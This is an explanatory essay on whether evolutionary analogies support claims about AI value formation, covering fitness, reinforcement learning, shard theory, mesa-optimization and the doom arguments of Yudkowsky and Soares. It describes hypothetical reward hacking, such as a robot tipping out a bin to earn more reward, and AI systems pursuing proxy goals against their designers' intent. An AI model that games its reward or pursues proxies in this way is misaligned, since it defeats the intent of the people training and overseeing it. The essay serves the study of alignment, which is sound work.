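# Do evolutionary analogies support claims about how AI systems form their values?

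## Background: how natural selection and reinforcement learning shape behaviour

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. Evolutionary analogies in this field compare the history that gave humans their motives with the training that gives AI systems theirs. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people do not generally aim to spread their genes. Some writers infer that a trained AI system will likewise end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Others answer that the two processes differ too much to support this inference. Much of the dispute depends on how natural selection and reinforcement learning work, and on the words "fitness", "reward" and "value", which the two sides do not always use in the same way.

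### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection makes inherited traits more or less common in a population, depending on how well the organisms that have them survive and reproduce. Suppose some beetles in a wood are green and others brown, colour runs in families, and birds spot the green ones more easily. Brown beetles then leave more offspring on average, and after enough generations most beetles in the wood are brown, without any beetle having to try to be.

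Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that natural selection requires some organisms to reproduce more than others because of a difference in their design. If a falling tree happens to kill the green beetles and miss the brown ones, brown beetles become more common, but not through natural selection. Fitness, likewise, is the number of offspring an organism can expect to have given its traits, not the number it actually has. If lightning kills one of two identical twins at the age of ten and the other raises four children, the twins still had the same fitness.

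Counting only an organism's own offspring leaves a puzzle, though. Worker ants are typically sterile. They spend their lives feeding larvae and tending the queen, so their personal fitness is zero, and yet the genes behind this behaviour persist. The biologist William Hamilton gave the standard solution in 1964. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives, provided that the help is worth enough to them. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* sets out, Hamilton's rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

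$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both in expected offspring, and *r* is their relatedness: the probability that the two carry copies of a single ancestor's gene at a given place in the genome. It is ½ for full siblings, ¼ for a grandparent and grandchild, and ⅛ for first cousins.

Suppose a gene makes a bird share its food in a hard winter. The bird then raises one fewer offspring on average, and the bird it feeds raises three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so the gene spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, *rb* is ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, so the gene becomes rarer. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread.

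Inclusive fitness, which alignment writers usually call inclusive genetic fitness, combines both sides of this sum into one measure of how well an organism's genes spread. It is the organism's personal fitness plus its effects on others' fitness, each multiplied by *r*. Feeding the sibling changes the bird's inclusive fitness by −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and feeding the cousin changes it by −1 + 0.375 = −0.625. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives a looser version, which adds up the kin's entire reproductive output. The stricter definition counts only the difference the organism makes, so nieces who would have hatched anyway add nothing.

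Birds do not do this arithmetic, or even need to recognise their relatives, because a crude rule such as "feed whatever is in the nest" usually directs help to relatives anyway. Being in the nest is then a *proxy* for being kin, meaning something that went together with the selected result in the past. When a cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, the chick that hatches there is not kin, but the host still feeds it.

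### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it increased its bearers' fitness. The host bird's feeding rule and the human taste for sugar are both adaptations. The taste for sugar is a common example in alignment writing, partly because of two 2007 essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI.

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An *adaptation-executer* is an organism that acts on drives that used to raise fitness, without aiming at fitness itself. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce. People who liked sweet and fatty food ate more of it when they could find it, and left more descendants. Sweetness was a good proxy for calories, and calories for survival. In rich countries today, calories are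 cheap and eating too many is harmful, but the taste for sweet and fatty food hasn't changed. If taste tracked fitness, according to the *adaptation executors* wiki page on the forum LessWrong, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Yudkowsky distinguishes between a taste bud's cause, shape and consequence. The cause is generations of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, which makes an animal more inclined to repeat what it has just done. The consequence, in a modern city, may be weight gain and fewer children. Only the shape is inside the organism. An adaptation-executer can also be intelligent. Someone may plan a trip across town very well to satisfy a taste for a particular cake.

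In the second essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that selection produced a taste for sugar rather than a desire for descendants because eating and its reproductive benefits are far apart in time. An animal eats sugary food in autumn, stores the energy as fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. An animal brain that cannot foresee this sequence cannot learn from the birth of young in summer that eating the autumn fruit helped, but it can learn from a pleasant taste a second after the bite. Selection therefore favoured genes for brains that produce a reward signal on tasting sugar, and the animal learns for itself which trees to visit.

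In that story, selection across generations determines what the brain finds rewarding, and *within-lifetime learning* determines how the animal pursues those rewards. Yudkowsky writes that when human ancestors later became able to plan far ahead, they planned for the things they already found rewarding. They could not have planned explicitly for inclusive fitness, because the concept did not exist before the twentieth century.

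### Reinforcement learning

In computing, reinforcement learning is training in which actions followed by a high score become more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the training program uses it to update the system. The word suggests something the system enjoys, and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this has misled people. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he proposes the term "cognition-updater" instead and applies it to a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. The example below follows his robot through the training process, using a few invented numbers.

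The robot's camera captures an image of a room with a crumpled can on the floor. A neural network processes the image and assigns a probability to each possible next action: 20% to reaching for the can, 50% to driving on, and 30% to turning towards the window. This mapping from situations to actions is the *policy*. The program draws an action according to these probabilities, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new image. Sixty actions later, the can drops into the bin. A person watching presses a button, and the program records a reward of 1.

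Now the program has to work out which parts of the system produced the rewarded result and should change. This problem, called *credit assignment*, is hard because the program receives a single number after sixty actions. That number is the same for reaching for the can, which helped, and turning to the window, which did not. A simple algorithm compares the whole attempt with an average one and makes all sixty actions slightly more likely if it went better, or slightly less likely if it went worse. This works over thousands of attempts because turning to the window occurs about as often in failures as in successes, so its gains and losses cancel, while reaching for the can occurs mostly in successes. More elaborate algorithms also estimate at each step whether the robot's prospects have improved.

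Finally, the program updates the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the probability of reaching for the can in that situation rises from 20% to perhaps 21%. Because the network uses the same parameters in every situation, the update also affects its behaviour elsewhere. For example, the robot becomes a little more likely to reach for a bottle on a tiled floor. Then the loop starts again. Algorithms that adjust the parameters directly in whichever direction raises the expected reward are called *policy gradient* methods, and Turner's essay is about these.

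Turner first wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this claim because it is not true in general for policy gradient methods, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The difference matters for inferring what is going on inside the network from a record of rewards.

### What designers want, what training rewards and what the system values

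A standard textbook that Turner quotes describes reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This definition describes what the training algorithm is meant to do. Whether the trained policy itself aims at reward is a separate question, though it is easy to confuse the two.

The people who built the robot want a clean room, but they reward it for each piece of rubbish that lands in the bin. A robot that tips the bin out and fills it again can collect reward all afternoon while the room gets no cleaner. The fault lies in the choice of reward, since the robot's behaviour fits that reward perfectly well.

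Suppose the designers fix this so that the reward tracks a clean room exactly, but every bin in the training rooms is red. A policy that steers rubbish towards bins and one that steers it towards red objects would earn the same reward throughout training. Turner argues more generally that when training selects for reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. Redness is a proxy here, as sweetness was for calories. The two policies behave differently only when someone puts the robot in a house with a grey bin and a red sofa.

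A trained system's *learned value* is what it steers towards across situations, as distinct from what it was scored on. If the robot carries the can to the sofa, it shows *inner misalignment*, which means it is pursuing something other than its training objective. A robot that gets stuck in the new house does not show inner misalignment, because it is not competently pursuing anything there. The learned value could also be the reward itself. Turner's test for this is to make the robot choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. He calls the robot a reward optimizer if it reliably goes for the button and leaves the can on the floor. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce one.

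"Value" has a richer sense when applied to people. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who works closely with Turner, divides human values into two parts: which plans come to mind, and which plan a person prefers when comparing several. To illustrate the first part, someone thinking about how to get a mother out of a burning building imagines firefighters carrying her out, but does not think of an explosion, which would also get her out.

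### How a language model gets its training

The AI systems at issue today are mostly language models, which are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next fragment of a word from the text before it. Training uses an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's parameters slightly after every batch of predictions. The network takes no actions and gets no reward at this stage. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers before using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next fragment, and the reward is a score for the finished answer. That score may come from a second network trained on people's judgements of which answers are better, or from an automatic check, such as running the code that the model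 wrote.

According to Pope's 2023 account, most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and a little reinforcement learning afterwards directs them. Those proportions are out of date, because developers now put far more effort into reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and programming. Pretraining still usually comes first, though it doesn't have to, and Pope mentions research that included a signal of human preferences in pretraining from the start. When pretraining does come first, a language model differs from the robot because reinforcement learning begins on a network that has already learned a good deal about rubbish, bins, sofas and reward. Turner noted in 2022 that this changes the starting point in ways he had not yet tried to analyse.

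*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes Pope and Turner's shard theory as a research programme to explain the systematic relationships between the rewards a learner receives and the values it ends up with, in AI systems and in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time this forms a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. On this view, a person's values are a large collection of shards, most of which concern friends, food or jokes rather than reward itself. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 of "a thousand shards of desire", meaning the many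 things that evolution made rewarding, whereas Pope and Turner's shards form within a person's lifetime, out of what that person was doing and thinking when the rewards came.

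## Write out the claim and how strong it is

People who cite evolution in arguments about AI draw conclusions of very different strength from it. Some conclude only that a trained system *can* end up with values other than the ones its training rewarded. Others conclude that it almost certainly will, and that the result will be fatal. Four separate claims go by the name of "the evolution argument":

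1. Possibility: selecting for X need not produce something that pursues X.
2. Likelihood: training will usually produce something that does not pursue its training objective.
3. Distance: once the system is capable, its values will be far from the intended ones.
4. Content: the system will value for their own sake the things that used to bring reward.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. If a system misses its training objective by too little to matter, the likelihood claim holds and the distance claim fails. The content claim can hold even when developers get what they wanted, for example if they reward a robot for helping people and it comes to value helping people for its own sake.

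### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) supplied the biological half of the analogy, that people carry out evolved adaptations rather than pursue fitness itself. Alignment writers later used the term "optimization daemon" for a goal-seeking process that arises inside the product of another goal-seeking process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues report in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They thought it made people imagine something too human, so they proposed drier terms. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten post for general readers, explained their paper, starting with evolution.

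The conclusions became much stronger in 2022. That year Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A central AI alignment problem*, on why a system's capabilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment. In 2025 the two published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses an analogy to human evolution.

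### Possibility

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it searches for nothing; the person who designed it did the searching. Training counts as an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network also searches, say through plans, there are two optimizers. The paper's names for them are the *base optimizer* (training) and the *mesa-optimizer* (the network), from a Greek word for "below". Nothing guarantees that the two have the same objective, and natural selection and the human brain are the paper's illustration:

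- Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness.
- It produced humans, who pursue many things but do not generally aim at spreading their genes.
- Therefore a process that selects for X can produce something that pursues other things.

A single example is enough to show that something can happen, and Hubinger and colleagues use the evolutionary analogy for little more than that. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they do not expect it to live up to intense scrutiny. The argument from evolution fails only if fitness is the wrong description of what natural selection favours, or if people do pursue fitness. Both objections have defenders. Even if one of them succeeded, the possibility claim would still be well supported, because the example of a robot trained only in rooms with red bins supports it without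 any biology.

### Likelihood

Getting from "can" to "usually" takes more than an example. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has quoted an introduction to inner alignment that takes this step openly. Inner misalignment may be probable, its author suggests, because it has already occurred in the biggest optimization process that humans did not cause. Yudkowsky makes a similar remark in *AGI Ruin*. Training hard on an exact objective does not make a system pursue that objective, he writes, and "it is what happened in the only case we know about". Written out, the argument is:

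- In the one known case where a selection process produced a highly capable mind, that mind does not pursue what the process selected for.
- AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects brought this about.
- Therefore AI training will usually produce systems that do not pursue their training objective.

The first premise rests on one case, humans. A LessWrong user called tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that humans are only one of evolution's products and that much more of life consists of bacteria and trees. But on Hubinger and colleagues' definitions, a tree doesn't pursue anything. It follows simple rules that natural selection shaped, so it neither succeeds nor fails at pursuing fitness and doesn't add a second case. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, which is about mechanisms and can't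 be established by any amount of detail about human behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues also think that a mismatch is the usual result, but their main argument for this does not depend on evolution. They summarise the relation between the two objectives like this:

$$\theta^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

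Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π<sub>θ</sub> for the policy they produce, *O*<sub>base</sub> for the training objective and *O*<sub>mesa</sub> for the network's own objective. On the right, the network selects the policy that scores highest on *O*<sub>mesa</sub>, and on the left, training selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on *O*<sub>base</sub>. *O*<sub>mesa</sub> does not appear on the left, so it affects training only through behaviour. Two networks that behave identically therefore get the same score, even if their own objectives differ.

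Suppose an AI system is trained in a room where pressing a button is the only way to switch on a lamp, and its reward depends on the lamp being on. A system whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. Many objectives fit the rewarded behaviour in this way, but only one is the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that their objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere.

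This argument counts objectives, but training does not draw them at random. If training strongly favours simple objectives, for instance, we can infer little about the odds from the count. Hubinger and colleagues reply that favouring simplicity probably makes pseudo-alignment more likely, because among so many pseudo-aligned objectives several will usually be simpler than the right one. They also expect a system that improves in small steps to become good at pursuing proxies first and then possibly to become better aligned, so further training might correct the problem. The argument covers only networks that search for ways to reach an objective, which in 2019 they expected mainly among systems more advanced than those that then existed.

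### Distance

Yudkowsky and Soares need a system whose values end up a long way from the intended ones. In their book they write that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, quote the passage in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in order to attack it. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

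- Developers have to train a system in safe conditions, while it is too weak to do great harm.
- A more capable system faces different situations and has options that it did not have in training.
- Its capabilities still work there, but its values no longer lead to the results that they led to in training.
- Therefore the values of a capable system will be far from the intended ones.

The first two premises come from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky points out that nobody can train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalizing it afterwards. Soares uses evolution to support the third. He begins with apes that eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They cannot reason about inclusive genetic fitness. Their human descendants can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes when they gained this ability, and they went on to invent condoms.

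Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness late in human history, and that farming did not cause the change. In his account, contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst, too fast for natural selection to respond, and people also began to reflect on themselves much more. Many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness then failed together. He expects fast gains in AI capability to have a similar effect.

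Yudkowsky writes that he would gladly take a powerful system that carried out some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a system with a few odd tastes is close enough not to count as "far." The size of the human departure from fitness therefore matters for this claim, whereas any departure would be enough for the possibility claim.

The book also uses evolution to show that outcomes are hard to predict. A review of it, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, quotes the example of the peacock, whose long tail makes it harder to flee from predators. Early peahens developed a preference for large tails, the preference reinforced itself, and tails grew. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if evolution started again from very similar circumstances, the result would be wildly different. But a result can be unpredictable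 and still good, like the exact wording of a good translation. To get from "unpredictable" to "far", Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, which they do hold, that acceptable values make up a tiny share of the possible ones. They write that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of those would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard. This is another argument from counting, and it too depends on which goals training favours.

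AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents the analogy as a warning to readers who assume that repeatedly selecting friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs. The possibility claim is enough to support that warning, but a forecast of distance needs the third premise to hold for AI training in particular. The book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, acknowledges that natural selection differs from gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters) and lists the difference among the questions that the chapter covers.

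### Content

We can't tell from any of this what a trained system will value. Hubinger and colleagues suggest why humans ended up with drives for food, company and mates. To learn not to stub its toe, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues call this *pre-computation*, and they expect it in complicated training environments too, because a system that pursues good proxies directly can use its computation to make better plans.

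DragonGod, a LessWrong writer, has made a more general proposal from the same sort of observation. Fear promoted survival in mammals, play promoted exploration, friendship promoted cooperation, and love promoted reproduction and the survival of young. Mammals nevertheless seem to value these things for themselves and not as means to fitness. DragonGod took this as significant evidence for shard theory's account of how values form. As an argument about AI it becomes:

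- Things that regularly raised fitness in the past became things that mammals value for their own sake.
- Reinforcement learning forms values in the same way, with reward in the place of fitness.
- Therefore a trained system will value for their own sake the things that used to bring reward.

Turner, one of shard theory's founders, declined this support, saying that he considers evolution unrelated to the cases the theory covers. He added that reasoning from selection often proves too much. Shard theory is about learning that starts mostly from scratch. Mammals are relevant only insofar as their brains learn this way, and even then the theory's explanation doesn't involve fitness. For example, natural selection may explain why a friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry, but shard theory takes that effect as its starting point.

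DragonGod had already admitted not having a firm grasp of how selection shapes the circuits behind values, and agreed with Turner that the mechanism matters. DragonGod still maintained that genes for fitness-promoting values would spread even in a species whose members learn mostly from scratch. But the proposal had not predicted which values would emerge, and this seriously limits the content claim. Many things accompany reward in any training run, so a developer learns little from hearing that the system will come to value some of them.

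### How much the human case adds

Some of the disagreement over evolution arises because people interpret the same words as different claims. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejected what he called a frequently repeated argument. It says that evolution optimised humans for fitness but humans did not end up optimising for it, so we should not expect an AI optimised for human values to optimise for those values. A commenter agreed with most of his biology but thought the argument still held.

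Sotala then realised that the argument had a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, developers who train an AI to carry out a goal in one context have no particular reason to expect it to keep doing so once the context changes enough. Sotala accepts this. In the strong version, they have good reason to expect its behaviour to change so much that the goal becomes practically unrecognisable. He thinks the human record does not support this. The commenter replied that the case for inner misalignment had only ever needed the weak version.

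They then argued about the eradication of smallpox. The commenter pointed out that for almost all of history nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease, and then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people did it without acquiring any new drive. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are old, but the commenter argued that they are abstract enough to lead to unprecedented behaviour, and that an AI's drives might do the same with much worse results. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood a story about magic that destroys a disease for ever, and might have cheered. He thought that if an AI's values carried over to new situations in the same way, people would generally be happy with the outcome.

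Sotala's smallpox story suggests that drives can survive a huge change of circumstances and still make sense to people who had them before the change. But the ancient listeners in the story share the drives of the doctors they cheer, whereas developers cannot assume they share an AI system's drives just because it behaved well in training.

Sotala was unsure in 2023 whether anyone held the strong version. Two years later Yudkowsky and Soares wrote "vanishingly unlikely", which is hard to read as anything else. The weak version is only that we have no reason to expect values to persist. That justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that they won't persist, so it can't justify odds that low.

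Garfinkel asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what we learn from the fact that humans care about things besides their genes, if we already accept that several goals usually fit the behaviour that training rewards, as with the button and the lamp. His correspondent answered that it adds very little, except perhaps as an argument against someone who assumes that the simplest goal that fits will be the intended one.

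Garfinkel went further and suggested that humans who cared *only* about spreading their genes would be a more worrying precedent. He used violence as an example. Ancestors who killed at random often died or became outcasts, although killing was sometimes advantageous, and high estimates put the average at about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and will give up a lot to avoid committing it, whereas a creature that cared only about its genes would refrain only when murder didn't help spread them. But the human aversion gives way under strong enough incentives, a small minority barely have it, and it is weaker for killing with a drone than with a rock. Garfinkel gave the human record a B− as a precedent for training AI systems not to murder.

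His correspondent thought even a B− was too generous, because AI systems will not be trained in anything like the conditions that human ancestors lived in. But that objection applies to the condom example as much as to the murder example. Unless someone can say which differences matter, it rules out the alarming examples along with the reassuring ones.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
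| Possibility | At least one process that selects for X has produced something that pursues other things. Humans are such a case if natural selection favours fitness and people do not aim at it. |
| Likelihood | Many objectives fit the rewarded behaviour, and training usually settles on one other than the training objective. For evolution to support this, whatever gave humans their drives must have a counterpart in AI training. |
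| Distance | Values that gave good results in training give very bad ones once the system is more capable. For evolution to support this, people must have moved far from fitness, for reasons that also apply to AI systems. |
| Content | A system comes to value for their own sake the things that regularly accompanied reward. For evolution to support this, mammals must have acquired their values in a way that resembles reinforcement learning. |

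## Check what evolution selected for and how far humans depart from it

In 2023, Sotala disputed the argument's two biological premises, that natural selection optimised humans for fitness and that humans do not pursue it. In his view, selection does not target fitness, which is only a measurement, and proponents of the argument overlook how much people still want the things that selection favoured in their ancestors.

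### Fitness as a target or a measurement

Sotala takes one of his examples from a textbook on evolution. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their neighbours, along with an antidote that protects them from it. Both take energy to make. While these bacteria are rare, making both is worth the energy because the toxin removes competitors. Once they have taken over, every bacterium left is immune, so one that keeps the antidote but stops making the toxin has more energy for dividing. After the toxin has disappeared, the antidote is a waste of energy too, and bacteria without it take over. The whole population is then defenceless, so a bacterium with both toxin and antidote does well again, and the cycle repeats.

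Some invented numbers show what fitness measures here. Suppose toxin-makers are 10% of a population, and each leaves 1.1 descendants for every one that another bacterium leaves. Their relative fitness is then 1.1, and their share of the next generation is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 1.1}{0.10 \times 1.1 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.11}{1.01} \approx 10.9\%$$

Now suppose their neighbours have become immune, and the toxin-makers' relative fitness drops to 0.9. By the same calculation, their share falls from 10.9% to about 9.9%. Selection favoured making the toxin in one generation and disfavoured it in the next. Sotala concludes that selection had no fixed target here. The figures 1.1 and 0.9 only measure how strongly conditions favoured or disfavoured a trait.

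Similarly, *Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala also imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. He lets all the palest moths breed and only some of the darker ones, and in one generation the gene for paleness rises from 60% to 67.5% of the total. The gene has high fitness, but it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness rather than paleness. The equations stay the same if birds do the choosing instead, by eating the moths that show up against the bark.

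A commenter accepted the equations but thought the move from breeder to birds was a mistake. A breeder chooses a colour and breeds moths of that colour. In nature, the soot on the trees determines which moths survive, and the colour of the population follows. Dark moths spread in sooty towns and pale ones in clean woods because they survive and reproduce better there, so survival and reproduction are a better candidate for the target than either colour. Another commenter pointed out that animals moving from a cold place to a warm one evolve shorter coats, but that selection favours the same rule in both places, "long fur if it is cold, short fur if it is warm". Some animals do follow such a rule. With enough conditions added, it would amount to fitness itself.

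Sotala gives another example that limits what this constant target could be. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Trees replace bushes, but trunks take resources to grow. Once every plant is a tree, the trees shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did, so selection has lowered the average number of offspring. If selection has a constant target, it must be how well a gene does relative to its rivals.

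The commenter who objected to the birds also pointed out that what training rewards can shift too, especially when several AI systems train against each other. Early in the training of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, a tactic might earn reward by beating weak opponents, then stop earning it once they learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that training still rewarded AlphaGo for winning. A real counterpart to the bacteria would be a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. He added that developers can keep their criterion fixed, so an AI system should be more likely than a human to do what it was selected for.

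But making a toxin corresponds to a tactic in Go, and leaving more descendants than one's rivals corresponds to winning. In both cases, the tactic's usefulness changes while the standard for success stays the same. Sotala is right that nobody gave human ancestors the single explicit goal of having descendants, whereas a developer can try to train a single goal into an AI system. The two sides disagree about whether that attempt would work.

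The commenter also thought that the target of selection hardly matters. Some drives, like the one that makes people blink, are barely distinct from a behaviour. But abstract drives such as curiosity and altruism, which were behind the eradication of smallpox, can change behaviour abruptly whether selection had one target, many, or one that changed every century.

Sotala's approach also risks ruling out by definition any departure from what evolution selected for. If evolution selected for whichever traits spread, people will always have the traits it selected for. One reader complained that he couldn't see how this view could ever make a false prediction, since evolution selected him to have two eyes and he has two eyes. However, Sotala also claims that the drives selection favoured long ago still operate in modern cities, which could have been false. People still care for their children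 and get jealous, and he thinks they play computer games for much the same reasons that hunter-gatherers told stories.

On Sotala's reading, evolution no longer supports the possibility, likelihood or distance claims, because selection favoured certain drives and people have them. Only the content claim gains support, since people value the things that selection favoured. But the possibility claim does not require evolution to have a purpose, only a standard that one can state in advance and that the resulting creature does not aim at. "Genes that do better than their rivals become more common" is such a standard, and a biologist can state it before finding out whether the toxin gives an advantage. If people do not aim at this, evolution is still an example of the possibility claim, however one defines fitness.

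### Offers that people would refuse

Soares argued in 2022 that people do not aim to spread their genes. Enjoying beautiful scenery once led people to settle in safe places with plenty of food. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment with a device that finds such places more reliably by calculation. In case the change would make potential partners like you less, the offer includes an adjustment to your attractiveness that exactly cancels the loss. Someone who cared only about spreading genes would accept, and Soares expects that you would not.

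He then makes a harsher offer, in which someone kills you now and uses your atoms to build a being that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Most people would find this abhorrent. Soares says he would gladly accept the same deal if the being pursued what he himself would want on reflection, so his objection, at least, is to the goal of spreading genes and not simply a fear of death.

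Soares grants that no *small* change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. He also accepts that people care about having children, but doubts that they care whether their children have genomes. If your children were going to move from biological bodies to silicon, he asks, would you protest that almost everything of value had been lost?

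Soares concludes from these examples that if an AI system cared about goodness the way people care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good, though he says this conclusion is more open to argument. Two goals that overlap in ordinary life can differ enormously when something pursues one of them to the extreme, as love for one's children and concern for their DNA would in the silicon case. This is a version of the distance claim, which the offers don't establish. They reveal what people aim at, but not how much damage a small difference in aims does under extreme optimisation, and no human has yet had the power to test that.

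Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him. He thinks an AI system might likewise decide that people's wishes are too confused and conflicting to count as goals.

Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example of humans departing from what evolution selected for. Desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because babies need years of care, and hunter-gatherers have often limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing having children against other things, and that it still works. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them.

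A critic replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. He also argued that most men could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, as a few donors already do. In his view, those donors are special only in how much they want children, and he estimated that other men could gain more than 10,000% extra fitness with almost no sacrifice. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured using them. That explanation is right, but the critic would agree with it. Selection produced drives that worked in the ancestral environment, and those drives don't lead most men to donate today, even when they understand that donating would spread their genes.

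### Heritable traits and DNA molecules

In his question about silicon children, Soares assumes that moving away from DNA would be a failure by evolution's standard. He and Yudkowsky make a similar assumption in their book when they grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits and then ask, "But genes, specifically?" *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, objects that spreading one's genes means passing on traits.

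"Gene" can mean a unit of heredity (a Mendelian gene), such as whatever makes brown beetles have brown offspring, or a stretch of DNA (a molecular gene). If selection favoured having as many copies of the molecule as possible, animals should fill their cells with spare genomes, since DNA takes only a tiny part of their resources. They generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus, which contains their DNA. An animal with twice as much DNA as its neighbours but no more young would have no evolutionary advantage. The essay allows for a few in-between cases, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome.

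This weakens the silicon example. If the children's inherited traits continued in silicon and passed to their own descendants, the parents' genes would arguably still be spreading in the Mendelian sense, so parents who don't care about DNA may not be departing from fitness at all. The other examples hold whether or not genes have to be DNA. A being that spread your traits as widely as possible would be no more welcome as a replacement for you than one that spread your DNA, and the man who doesn't visit the sperm bank passes up a chance to spread his heritable traits as well as his DNA.

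The essay also argues that humans are somewhat "aligned" with the spread of their genes, because most people want there to be many people like themselves in the future. It suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have led to fewer people, since drives that have little to do with babies helped to build industrial civilisation, which fed a much larger population. A commenter objected that nobody can measure what would have happened to people with different drives. The number of babies is easy to measure, and it is far better than chance but far below the maximum.

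### A population of billions

Jacob Cannell thinks humans are a great success by evolution's measure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he treats evolution as an optimiser whose score is something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. He puts the human score above 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. The Dawn report *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024) gives the human population as 8.2 billion, so Cannell's estimate implies that a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members.

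Cannell says Soares is criticising a detail of the design and ignoring how well it performed. He argues that making people calculate their genetic fitness would probably have been a stupid design, so humans evolved many overlapping drives instead. These drives fail in many individuals, but that doesn't matter if the species thrives. Some people do consciously want as many descendants as possible, and if the other drives failed too often, the genes behind that wish would spread.

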